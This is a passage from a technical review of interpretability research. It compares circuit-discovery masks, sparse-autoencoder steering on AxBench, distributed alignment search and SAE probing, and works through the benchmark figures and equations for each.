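In September 2026, Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), a learned mask, took first place on MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Earlier masks needed separate training for each circuit size, but MAttr learns one ranking for all sizes. At each training step, it draws a random size *k*, sets the gates so that they add up to *k*, and adjusts the scores behind them to strengthen the model's preference for the original answer.

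A circuit that matched the model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of 1. An average of 5.6 means that MAttr's circuits favor the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that overshoot at some sizes can hide poor performance at others, and that large circuits dominate CPR because half the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. They therefore propose a second score, compactness, which counts how often the circuit still favors the original answer and gives small circuits more weight. MAttr also scored well on compactness, although integrated gradients, the technique underlying EAP-IG, scored slightly higher for some kinds of component.

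Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested MAttr's published node circuits on MIB's 12 combinations of model and task and found that most of MAttr's CPR lead came from overshoot. Based on their figures, the average CMD is about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. MAttr's average is worse than the 0.75 for a random order, but CMD has no upper limit, so a few extreme cases could account for much of it. MAttr's circuits also recovered the behavior at smaller sizes than JuntaLearner's did, but this improves neither CPR nor CMD much.

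They also patched the circuit and left the rest of the model unchanged, to see whether the model needs those parts. In their 15 combinations of model and task, patching the heads that JuntaLearner ranked highest damaged task performance more than patching MAttr's top-ranked heads (0.65 against 0.55, where 1 is the effect of patching every head). The gap was similar after they subtracted the damage to other tasks (0.48 against 0.36). The two methods' faithfulness scores were nearly the same, at 0.59 and 0.58.

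Choosing by faithfulness can also lead to the wrong circuit when the method and the size stay the same. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits that one discovery method produced from different random seeds, and tests them on new data. Some circuits with higher faithfulness performed worse. In one set of such cases, choosing by faithfulness reduced performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

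## AxBench and the dispute over steering with sparse autoencoders

Mueller and colleagues support their finding that SAE features do no better than neurons by citing AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues released in January 2025. AxBench has two tasks: detecting a concept in a text, and steering, which means altering a model's activations so that its output includes the concept. SAEs did badly on both. Later papers argue that many SAE features can steer well, and that AxBench tested the wrong features or relied on incorrect labels for them.

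### Concepts, methods and judges

AxBench uses Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its main dataset has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two per model. The concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with short descriptions. Language models usually generate these descriptions from texts that activate the feature. Every concept therefore has an SAE feature that supposedly represents it, which should give SAEs an advantage, provided the description is accurate.

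The supervised methods learn each concept from 144 example responses, half of which contain it. The simplest, difference-in-means, takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. To detect the concept, a researcher measures how far a new activation points along the resulting vector *w*. To steer, the researcher adds a multiple of the vector while the model writes:

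h_new = h + αw

where α is the strength. For an SAE, *w* is the decoder direction of the chosen feature. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark, also uses a single direction. It trains that direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the example responses.

In the steering task, the model receives ordinary instructions that have nothing to do with the concept. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rates each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (*C*), following the instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*). The score is the harmonic mean:

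score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any rating is zero. Two examples from Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, show how this works. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma answered that "good evening" in French is "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The ratings were 2, 2 and 1, which gives 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, it answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. This response scored zero because it ignored the instruction.

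Each concept has ten instructions. Five serve to choose the strength and the other five to measure the score.

### Scores in the original benchmark

In the detection task, methods that use the model's activations did best, with difference-in-means among the leaders, and SAEs were not competitive. The steering scores were:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
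|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

For prompting, another language model writes an instruction for Gemma to include the concept. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, trains small additions to the model's weights, while LoReFT trains edits to the model's activations on the prompt.

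An average score of 0.19 could come from one response in eight scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring zero, so it does not mean that the SAE steered every response a little.

The last three rows show that labels alone do not produce good steering. Difference-in-means uses labels, yet it is only slightly ahead of the SAE in two of the three columns. SAE-A uses them to pick the dictionary feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it, but does no better than the feature from Neuronpedia. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, but it learns that direction from the model's output. Labels seem to help steering much more when a method uses them to train the direction's effect on the output than when it uses them only to find a direction that detects the concept.

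### How steering differs from an interchange intervention

An interchange intervention sets the coordinate along a direction to its value on another input. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026) builds a steering method on this operation. Ordinary steering instead adds a fixed amount, whatever the coordinate was before. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, subtracting 3 from the country coordinate moves Paris from 2 (France) to −1 (Japan), but it also moves Tokyo from −1 to −4, which stands for no country. An interchange using Japan's value would leave both cities at −1.

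Some SAE steering sets the feature to a fixed value, which is closer to an interchange. Jørgensen and Hansen do this at every token, but they choose the value by trying settings from 100 to 575 and keeping the one with the best ratings. The feature may never take that value on a real input.

AxBench and MIB also measure different things. In MIB, swapping the carried digit in 17 + 25 succeeds only if the model answers 32. In AxBench, many different responses can count as successful steering, and the score doesn't check whether related concepts changed too, as RAVEL's Isolation score does. A feature that makes the model write about hair could therefore do well on AxBench even if the model never uses it to answer a question about hair. A direction that perfectly isolated the carried digit would succeed in MIB but would probably be useless for steering an essay. SAEs do poorly on both benchmarks,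 but neither result implies the other.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller (who also led the work on MIB) and Belinkov published the first major reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, in May 2025. They argue that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to what amplifying it does. For example, one feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary", but at high strength it makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from that word. By contrast, a layer-22 feature for hair, at the right strength, makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

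To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues compute an output score. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into word predictions, and keep the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. Then they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", turn the feature up strongly and find the highest-ranked of those tokens. With *r* for its rank, *p* for its probability and *V* for the size of the vocabulary,

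P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P after the intervention − P before it

For example, if the feature makes "hair" the top prediction with a probability of 0.8, its output score is about 0.8. Calculating the score requires no labelled texts. High scores occur mostly in later layers, and features with high scores seldom respond to the tokens they promote.

Arad and colleagues applied this filter to AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B. The table compares their scores with the ones from the original benchmark.

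| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original benchmark | 0.630 | 0.401 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement, which makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But much of the improvement appeared before they filtered anything. At layer 31, the unfiltered SAE scored 0.387, so the filter accounts for a quarter of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470. At layer 20, it accounts for about 70% of the rise.

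Arad and colleagues attribute the higher unfiltered scores to different instructions or an unstable judge. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. Their scoring method, as they describe it, may also have raised the scores. They average each rating over a concept's five test responses and then take the harmonic mean, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as taking the harmonic mean of each response first. For example, two responses might include the concept but ignore the instruction, while the other three do the reverse, with perfect ratings otherwise. Each response would score zero on its own, but averaging first gives ratings of 0.8, 1.2 and 2, and a score of 1.16. Averaging first can never lower a score, so comparing these SAE results with ReFT-r1's original score may favor the SAE.

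### Attempts to repeat the gain

Later tests of the output score have given conflicting results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and found that filtering by output score raised the average steering score on all three, for example from 0.133 to 0.233 on Gemma-2-2B. Their own filter raised it to 0.328. This filter measures how much turning up a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, whatever those tokens are. However, they grouped features by the size of this change, tested each group on steering and kept the best one for each SAE, so part of the gain may come from choosing the group by its steering results.

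Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found that filtering features by output score gave no gain on Gemma-2-2B under AxBench's protocol. They compared the filters on the same generated responses, so the judge and instructions were the same for each filter. Features with high output scores often produced text that was no longer fluent or ignored the instruction. Liu, Li and colleagues do not see their result as refuting the gain on the 9B model. They tested layer 20, while Wang and colleagues tested layer 12, and this difference may matter.

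Liu and colleagues also offer evidence that Neuronpedia's descriptions can mislead. They used an AI agent to describe separately what activates a feature and what it promotes. The two meanings differed for 71% of the 215 features whose descriptions both passed their tests. One feature responds to tourism but promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. Another responds to forms of the word "progress" and promotes British spellings. Compared with no filter, using these descriptions to choose features raised the average steering score by 23%, from 0.140 to about 0.17. This is still far below ReFT-r1's 0.509 on the same model and layer.

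A feature that is easy to describe is not necessarily good for steering either. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.30 between interpretability and steering scores across their 90 SAEs, which means that the more interpretable SAE steers better in about 65% of pairs.

### A supervised pipeline for labelling features

Jørgensen and Hansen's reply, from May 2026, replaces the Neuronpedia descriptions with labels that people wrote. These are the tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. The pipeline has four steps:

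1. Run the language model and the SAE on the posts, and record the share of each post's tokens that activate each feature.
2. For every pair of a feature and a tag, predict the tag whenever that share exceeds a threshold, and score how well the predictions match the real tags. Thresholds from 5% to 95% are tried, and the best one counts.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features with an output score below 0.001.
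4. Keep the 50 pairs with the highest match scores.

The match score is a version of F1, which balances missed posts against false alarms:

match = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

w = ((1 − π₀) / π₀) × (π / (1 − π))

TP counts the tagged posts that the feature identifies, FN the tagged posts it misses, and FP the untagged posts it wrongly picks out. π is the share of posts that have the tag. The weight *w* adjusts the score to what it would be if a share π₀ of posts had the tag, which makes scores for common and rare tags comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", and a feature identifies 60 of them and wrongly picks out five others. The weight is about 10, so the match score is 120 / (120 + 50 + 40), or 0.57. Ordinary F1 would be 0.73. The low value of π₀ favours features that seldom respond outside their topic.

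They applied the pipeline to 11 forums and to layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs have about 131,000 features, of which only 10 or 11 are active on a typical token. They tuned the pipeline on seven of the forums at layer 32 and kept the other forums and layer 17 for testing. To measure steering, they generated 20 responses at each strength and used cross-validation, so that they never scored a strength on the same responses they had used to choose it.

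On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA did in the original benchmark, where it scored about 0.6 on this model. A hundred random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions scored about as badly as SAEs had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall than the selected features, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the remaining deficit comes mainly from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model.

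Some of the low scores may be judging errors. With an "ornithology" feature turned up, the model described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave the answer zero for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave higher ratings than the judge on some aspects, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge favours particular methods.

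### Selecting features also selects concepts

AxBench tests how well every method steers towards each concept on a fixed list. Jørgensen and Hansen search a large dictionary and thousands of posts for the 50 best matches, so they never test a tag that lacks a good feature. Arad and colleagues' filter has a similar effect, because dropping a feature also drops its concept, while ReFT-r1's average still covers all 500. These experiments show that SAEs contain features that steer well, but not that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user names. SAE-A comes closer to testing that, since it searches the dictionary for each concept on a fixed list, and it scored only 0.186 at layer 20 of the 9B model.

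The concepts may also have become easier. Prompting scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler. LoRA might have improved too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain it on the new concepts, so their claim that SAEs are nearly on par with LoRA compares results on two different sets of concepts. Easier concepts can't explain all of the SAEs' improvement, however, because the gap between SAEs and prompting on the concept rating also narrowed.

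Jørgensen and Hansen say they also differ from AxBench by choosing a separate steering strength for each feature. This is unlikely to explain the gain because, according to Wang and colleagues, AxBench already uses a separately chosen strength for each concept.

Features that the pipeline selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, so selection helps even without the new labels. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the benefit came from finding features that closely match a tag. The pipeline did not work on Llama-3.1-8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with a different public collection of SAEs.

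The low score for SAEs on AxBench therefore reflects the whole procedure, which uses automatically written descriptions to pick a single feature from the dictionary to stand for each concept. The score is weak evidence about how well the dictionary could steer with better-chosen features. This defence of SAEs does not apply to MIB, which selected features with a mask trained on counterfactual labels and did not rely on descriptions.

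### Whether SAEs keep their advantage of needing no labels

The supervised pipeline needs at least 50 tagged posts for each concept. ReFT-r1 learns from 72 examples that contain the concept and 72 that don't, so the pipeline saves little labelling. It does save training, because one pass over the posts can label many features. Arad and colleagues' output score needs no labels, but its benefit is less certain.

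An SAE can still be useful when labels are available. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared steering vectors built from the same contrasting examples. One method used the difference between average activations, another used the direction of a linear probe, and a third combined the SAE features whose average activation differed most. The table gives success rates in percent for three tasks that are not part of AxBench.

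| Model and task | No steering | Difference-in-means | Probe | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 71.4 | 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 73.8 |

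The SAE features did best in five of the six cases, although the text became somewhat less fluent on Llama's sentiment task. Since all three methods use the same examples, the dictionary itself seems to help, perhaps by removing irrelevant differences between the examples. Liu, Wang and Zou also found that adding features with similar directions usually improved the results. SAEs often split a concept among several such features, so AxBench may have lowered their scores by using only one feature per concept.

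None of these comparisons includes a direction trained on the model's output, and such directions have improved a lot since AxBench appeared. In a follow-up from the same group, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to make responses with the concept more likely than responses without it, varying the steering strength during training. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, their steering vector scored 0.892, compared with 0.546 for the best filtered SAE. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 0.905 for a vector added only to tokens in the prompt. These vectors are also single directions, so the limits of adding one direction don't by themselves explain the SAE's lower score.

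Training a separate vector for each concept still requires examples of that concept. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, avoid this with FLAS, a network that takes a description of the concept as input and moves the activations in several small steps. They trained it on about 16,000 concepts and tested it on concepts outside the training set. It scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.113 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. FLAS needs a large labelled collection once, but no examples of a new concept. Not needing new labels was one of the main practical attractions of an SAE, and for steering alone, a supervised method can now do without them too.

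## Why methods trained on counterfactuals score higher

DAS outscores SAEs on almost every attribute and variable in RAVEL and MIB, and several differences between the methods could explain this. DAS is trained on nearly the same quantity that the benchmarks score, and its training searches over far more interventions than a mask over SAE features allows. Swapping SAE features also changes an activation differently than a DAS intervention does, and training for sparsity can split one concept across many features. Not all of these differences make DAS a better tool for understanding a model.

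### Training on the measured quantity

MIB counts how often the model gives the counterfactual answer after a swap. DAS is trained to make that same answer more probable, so training and test differ only in their examples. Mueller and colleagues call DAS's lead "not surprising", because no other method in their comparison learns its features from the hypothesised algorithm. They use DAS as an upper bound for methods that learn features without labels, and limit their criticism of SAEs to "known causal variables".

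The training objective can't explain everything, because the masks over neurons and SAE features use the same labels. MIB's easier science questions show how much each step adds. As in the color questions, the two variables are the position of the right answer and its letter. These are the accuracies, in percent, at each method's best layer:

| Method | Gemma-2: position | Letter | Llama-3.1: position | Letter |
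|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 | 84 | 99 |
| Mask on neurons | 80 | 99 | 82 | 100 |
| Mask on principal components | 81 | 98 | 83 | 100 |
| Mask on SAE features | 70 | 89 | 67 | 94 |
| Full vector | 74 | 100 | 72 | 100 |

For the position variable on Llama-3.1, DAS scores 17 points higher than the SAE mask. The neuron mask scores 15 points higher than the SAE mask, so learning new directions adds only two. On Gemma-2, the lead over the SAE mask is 18 points for DAS and ten for the neuron mask, so learning new directions adds eight. More than half of the SAE mask's deficit on this variable therefore comes from the SAE features themselves, since the neuron mask had the same counterfactual training and was no freer to build new directions. For cities, however, neurons and SAE features have similar scores, and most of DAS's lead comes from learning its own directions.

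### The search-space argument

Swapping a set of neurons is a special case of swapping a subspace. If the columns of *Q* are the axes of neurons 5 and 12, for instance, then the two coordinates that DAS exchanges are simply the values of those neurons. Let A(U) be the accuracy on the training pairs when the model swaps the subspace U. For every size *k*,

highest A(U) over all k-dimensional subspaces ≥ highest A(U) over subspaces spanned by k neurons

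because the subspaces on the right are among those on the left. The same holds for *k* principal components, which are just another set of axes.

DAS is much less constrained than a mask. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a mask that opens one gate has 2,304 options. A single DAS direction can point anywhere in that space, so specifying it takes 2,303 numbers. In general, specifying a *k*-dimensional subspace of a *d*-dimensional space takes *k*(*d* − *k*) numbers, which is 22,940 for ten directions in Gemma-2-2B.

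This guarantee covers only subspaces of the same size. A researcher fixes *k* for DAS in advance, while a mask can have any number of open gates. For the letter on Gemma-2, replacing the whole vector scored 100% and DAS scored 94%. The whole vector is also a subspace, with *k* equal to *d*, but DAS searched only smaller ones. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best subspace. Gradient descent may not find it, and Mueller and colleagues did not tune any of the methods exhaustively.

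The argument also doesn't establish that the best subspace for the training pairs will work on new ones. With few examples, a good fit can be a coincidence. Suppose DAS learns one direction *w* from *n* pairs, and let Δ be the difference between a pair's source and base activations. If *n* is smaller than the activation dimension *d* and the differences are linearly independent, then for any desired pattern of products *w*·Δ, some direction *w* produces it. Some direction therefore changes the activation in exactly the pairs that should change, even if the labels were assigned at random. A perfect fit still isn't guaranteed, because the change must also have the right effect on the model's answer.

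MIB's color questions provide only about 300 training pairs, far fewer than 2,304. Yet DAS found the position of the answer in over 90% of the test cases, so the directions it learned also worked beyond the training pairs. The benefit was smaller on indirect object identification in GPT-2, where the score is a squared error, so lower is better. For the position of the repeated name, DAS scored 2.20 and the neuron mask 2.22. For the name itself, the scores were 2.08 and 2.35.

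### The two swaps as equations

The search-space argument doesn't apply to SAEs, because an SAE swap is not always the swap of a subspace. To compare the two, let Δ again be the source activation minus the base activation, and let *P* = *QQ*ᵀ be the projection onto the DAS subspace. DAS adds the projected difference:

h_new = h_base + PΔ

For the SAE, let δᵢ be the value of feature *i* on the source minus its value on the base, and let *dᵢ* be its decoder direction. If *S* is the set of selected features, the swap adds a sum of decoder directions:

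h_new = h_base + (sum of δᵢdᵢ over the features in S)

This is MIB's version, which adds back the reconstruction error of the base, *e*_base. Otherwise, the right-hand side would also contain −*e*_base. The RAVEL tests by Huang and colleagues and in *SAEBench* don't add this error back, and Chaudhary and Geiger's equations for GPT-2 small have no error term either. In their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that such tests measure the edit and the damage from reconstruction together.

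Even in MIB, the source's error never reaches the base. Swapping every SAE feature gives

h_new = h_source − (e_source − e_base)

instead of h_source. An SAE mask with every gate open is therefore not equivalent to replacing the full vector. In *SAEBench*, however, adding the base's error back changed the RAVEL score by far less than the gap between SAEs and DAS, so how a benchmark treats that error is not the main cause of the gap.

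The equations also show when the two methods make the same change. Let *R* be everything that the SAE swap leaves behind, which is the change in the unselected features plus the change in the error:

Δ = (sum of δᵢdᵢ over S) + R

Substitute this into PΔ and set the result equal to the SAE's change. Rearranged, the condition is

PR = (I − P)(sum of δᵢdᵢ over S)

where *I* leaves a vector as it is. The left side lies inside the DAS subspace and the right side is at right angles to it, so they can be equal only if both are zero. The selected features' total change must therefore lie inside the subspace, and whatever the SAE leaves behind must have no component there.

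An SAE whose features span the right subspace may therefore still not reproduce the DAS swap exactly, although Chaudhary and Geiger expected an SAE to match DAS under that condition.

An example with two non-orthogonal directions shows that this can favor either method. Suppose a model represents country along (1, 0) and continent along (0.6, 0.8), and an SAE has found both directions. The base input has coefficients of 2 for country and 1 for continent, so its activation is (2.6, 0.8). The source input has coefficients of 5 and 3, so its activation is (6.8, 2.4).

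| Swap of the country | Change | New country | New continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | (3, 0) | 5 | 1 |
| DAS along (1, 0) | (4.2, 0) | 6.2 | 1 |

The SAE swap is exact. DAS overshoots because part of the continent's change also points along (1, 0), and tilting the DAS direction to avoid this would alter the continent. An SAE with the right features could therefore beat DAS in principle. In practice the overshoot may be harmless, because directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can be almost at right angles and the model only has to give the right answer.

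### How sparsity scatters a concept

In the equation for the SAE swap, a feature contributes nothing if it has the same value on both inputs. Feature absorption, which Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce, can cause this even when the inputs differ in the concept being tested. For example, an SAE might learn one feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs. The second feature would then be inactive on both a pig and a non-mammal, so swapping it would have no effect.

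The sparsity penalty makes this profitable. Suppose the activation for most mammals is *m* and the activation for a pig is *m* + *p*, where *m* and *p* have length one and are at right angles. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both activations perfectly:

| Dictionary | Active features for a pig | Penalty for a pig |
|---|---|---|
| Features along m and p | Two, each with value 1 | 2 |
| Features along m and (m + p)/√2 | One, with value √2 | 1.41 |

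The two dictionaries have the same loss on the other mammals, so the second has the lower total loss. Its "mammal" feature is zero on pigs. Suppose a researcher wants to turn a lizard into a mammal, using a pig as the source. Swapping the mammal feature changes nothing because it is zero for both animals, while swapping the pig feature transfers the species as well as the mammal property. DAS can still use the direction *m*.

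The gaps can be arbitrary. In an example from *SAEBench*, a feature for words that start with S misses 5% of them for no apparent reason.

In feature splitting, several features each cover part of a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in a Gemma-2-9B SAE that detects the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but does not respond to the French equivalent. Its score fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French; guessing would score 0.5. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that, because of splitting and absorption, information can be present even when its feature is inactive.

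A mask can collect the pieces of a split concept, but only if it has seen them. The effect of a small change in the gate of feature *i* is

∂h_new / ∂gᵢ = δᵢdᵢ

which is zero when the feature is inactive for both inputs. If a feature specific to Peru never becomes active in training, its gate receives no signal about whether to open, and the mask may fail on Lima. A DAS direction learned from other cities applies to every activation. This could be a considerable handicap for SAEs on new entities, but it isn't the whole explanation. SAEs also trailed DAS by a wide margin on GPT-2 small, where the test used the same cities as the training.

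Some SAE features have the right direction but never activate on the concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial model whose true features were known. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 features whose decoder direction closely matched a concept never activated when that concept was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a poorly trained SAE. One cause is that the model stores two concepts in opposite directions along the same line, while an SAE feature's activation can't be negative. Steering with such a feature can still work because the researcher adds the direction to the model's activations, but swapping the feature's value does nothing. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a matching feature, and one of those never activated on its concept. Seven is too few to estimate how common the problem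 is in real models.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and found that some also contain duplicates, which are distinct features with nearly identical decoder directions. The features that account for most of the activation were more redundant and harder to interpret than the rest. Duplicates should hurt a mask less than absorption does, because the mask can swap them together.

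None of these studies measures how much of the gap between SAEs and DAS comes from scattered concepts. The closest evidence is the *C2R* experiment, in which reducing absorption barely improved RAVEL scores.

### What training without labels can guarantee

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can separate a dataset's underlying factors from unlabelled examples alone, unless it makes assumptions about the data and the model.

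For example, if two factors vary independently and follow the same bell curve, plotting them against each other gives a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree turn. A method given only the cloud cannot distinguish the original axes from the turned ones, each of which mixes both factors. A few labelled examples would be enough to identify the original axes.

The theorem does not rule out SAEs, because sparsity is the kind of assumption it requires. If both factors are usually zero, most points lie on one axis or the other, so the points form a cross whose arms show where the axes are.

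But an SAE can miss the true features even when they are sparse. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, assume that activations are sums of sparse features along fixed directions, which is the case SAEs are designed for. They show that when the SAE has more features than the model does, many different solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly. In one artificial example with four true features, the SAE reached almost zero loss without recovering any of them.

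Training can also get stuck. In another of their examples, one SAE feature responds to two true features and a second SAE feature is dead. A loss of 0 is possible, but the loss stays at 1 because no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it. Their analysis leaves out the sparsity penalty, which would exclude some bad solutions but can also favor a bad one, as the pig example shows.

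SAEs that reconstruct better may even recover fewer of the true directions. In Bal's artificial model, SAEs that kept 13 active features had about one thirty-fourth of the reconstruction loss of SAEs that kept four, but they recovered only 11% of the true directions, while the sparser SAEs recovered all of them. Recovery therefore depends heavily on using the right number of active features, which nobody knows for a real language model.

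Tang and colleagues improved recovery by anchoring some of the SAE's features to known directions, which reintroduces a form of supervision. BeFOND and the mixture of factor analyzers improved on ordinary SAEs without using concept labels to learn their features.

### The same pattern in probing

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE features on a task without interventions, where a classifier learns to detect a concept from labelled examples. Counterfactual training and the mechanics of swapping therefore cannot explain the results. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each text, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token in layer 20.

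The baselines were five kinds of classifier that use the activation directly, from logistic regression to a small neural network. The SAE probes used logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. A search over many SAEs will sometimes produce a winner by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each dataset on validation data, as a practitioner might, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result on test data.

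With up to 1,024 training examples, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful features is less able to fit noise. They tried as few as two training examples, very unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" examples, and wrong labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average score in any of these conditions. On eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

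Earlier researchers reported small advantages for SAE probes that combine features from all the tokens in a text. In a test on 60 datasets, these probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines combine tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that another study with favorable results for SAEs also used a last-token baseline, but caution that the studies differ in other ways.

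Probes on SAE features and probes on activations use the same labels, but only the SAE probes are restricted to a fixed dictionary, as in the comparison between DAS and an SAE mask. The encoder computes the SAE features from the activation, so the features can't contain more information about the answer than the activation does. They can only make that information easier to use, and on these datasets they seldom did. SAEs with more active features gave better probes, just as they gave better RAVEL scores in *SAEBench*.

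Newer SAEs may have narrowed the gap. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) state that improved designs have answered the objections based on probing results. Their own design, which learns to transform the activations before choosing features, beats both the raw activations and other SAEs on *SAEBench*, but they report only marginal gains on the datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues.

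### Discovering concepts that nobody has named

Every comparison so far begins with a concept that a researcher has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong test of what SAEs are for. Probing, steering and the search for a causal variable all require a known concept, but other research tries to discover the concepts. For example, a sociologist may want to know what information from a hearing influences a judge's bail decision, or an auditor which features of an application affect a hiring model.

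DAS can't discover concepts that researchers haven't thought of, because it needs counterfactual pairs built around a known concept. An SAE provides thousands of candidate features, from which a researcher can select those that meet some criterion. On this view, the benchmarks do the hardest part for DAS by specifying the concept in advance, and then measure how well DAS locates it in the model.

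Peng and colleagues add that mistakes matter less in discovery than in detection. An SAE feature that misses some examples makes a bad detector, but a researcher can still use it to find a concept. The researcher can then label the texts for that concept without the feature and check whether the pattern holds.

Movva also led the main experiment that they cite. It looked for concepts that predict how much engagement a news headline attracts, or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. The procedure has three steps:

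1. Train an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the outcome.
3. Have a language model describe each selected feature, which gives a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests receive more engagement".

One baseline skipped the SAE and selected dimensions of the raw embeddings. Others asked a language model for hypotheses directly, or used topic models or short word sequences. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the baselines, and human raters found them more helpful. The comparison with raw embedding dimensions isolates what the SAE adds. It tests whether SAEs reveal patterns in texts, not whether their features are variables that a language model uses.

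Researchers have used the same approach to study language models' outputs. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison that used SAE features to find that a larger version of the OLMo2 model was better at archaic spellings, such as "wood" for "would". In another study, researchers used SAE features to find that the people who rated chatbot answers for training data often preferred toxic ones. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* presents tools for finding such differences between collections of text. Neel Nanda, the senior author of the probing study, also worked on these tools, so the two camps overlap.

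Researchers can also discover how a model computes its output. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, using close relatives of SAEs, studied a model that completed a rhyme for "grab it" with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model began writing the second line, which suggests that it had planned the rhyme, and interventions supported this. For the sum 36 + 59, the researchers found one feature for a last digit of 5 and another for adding numbers near 40 and 50, which together lead to 95.

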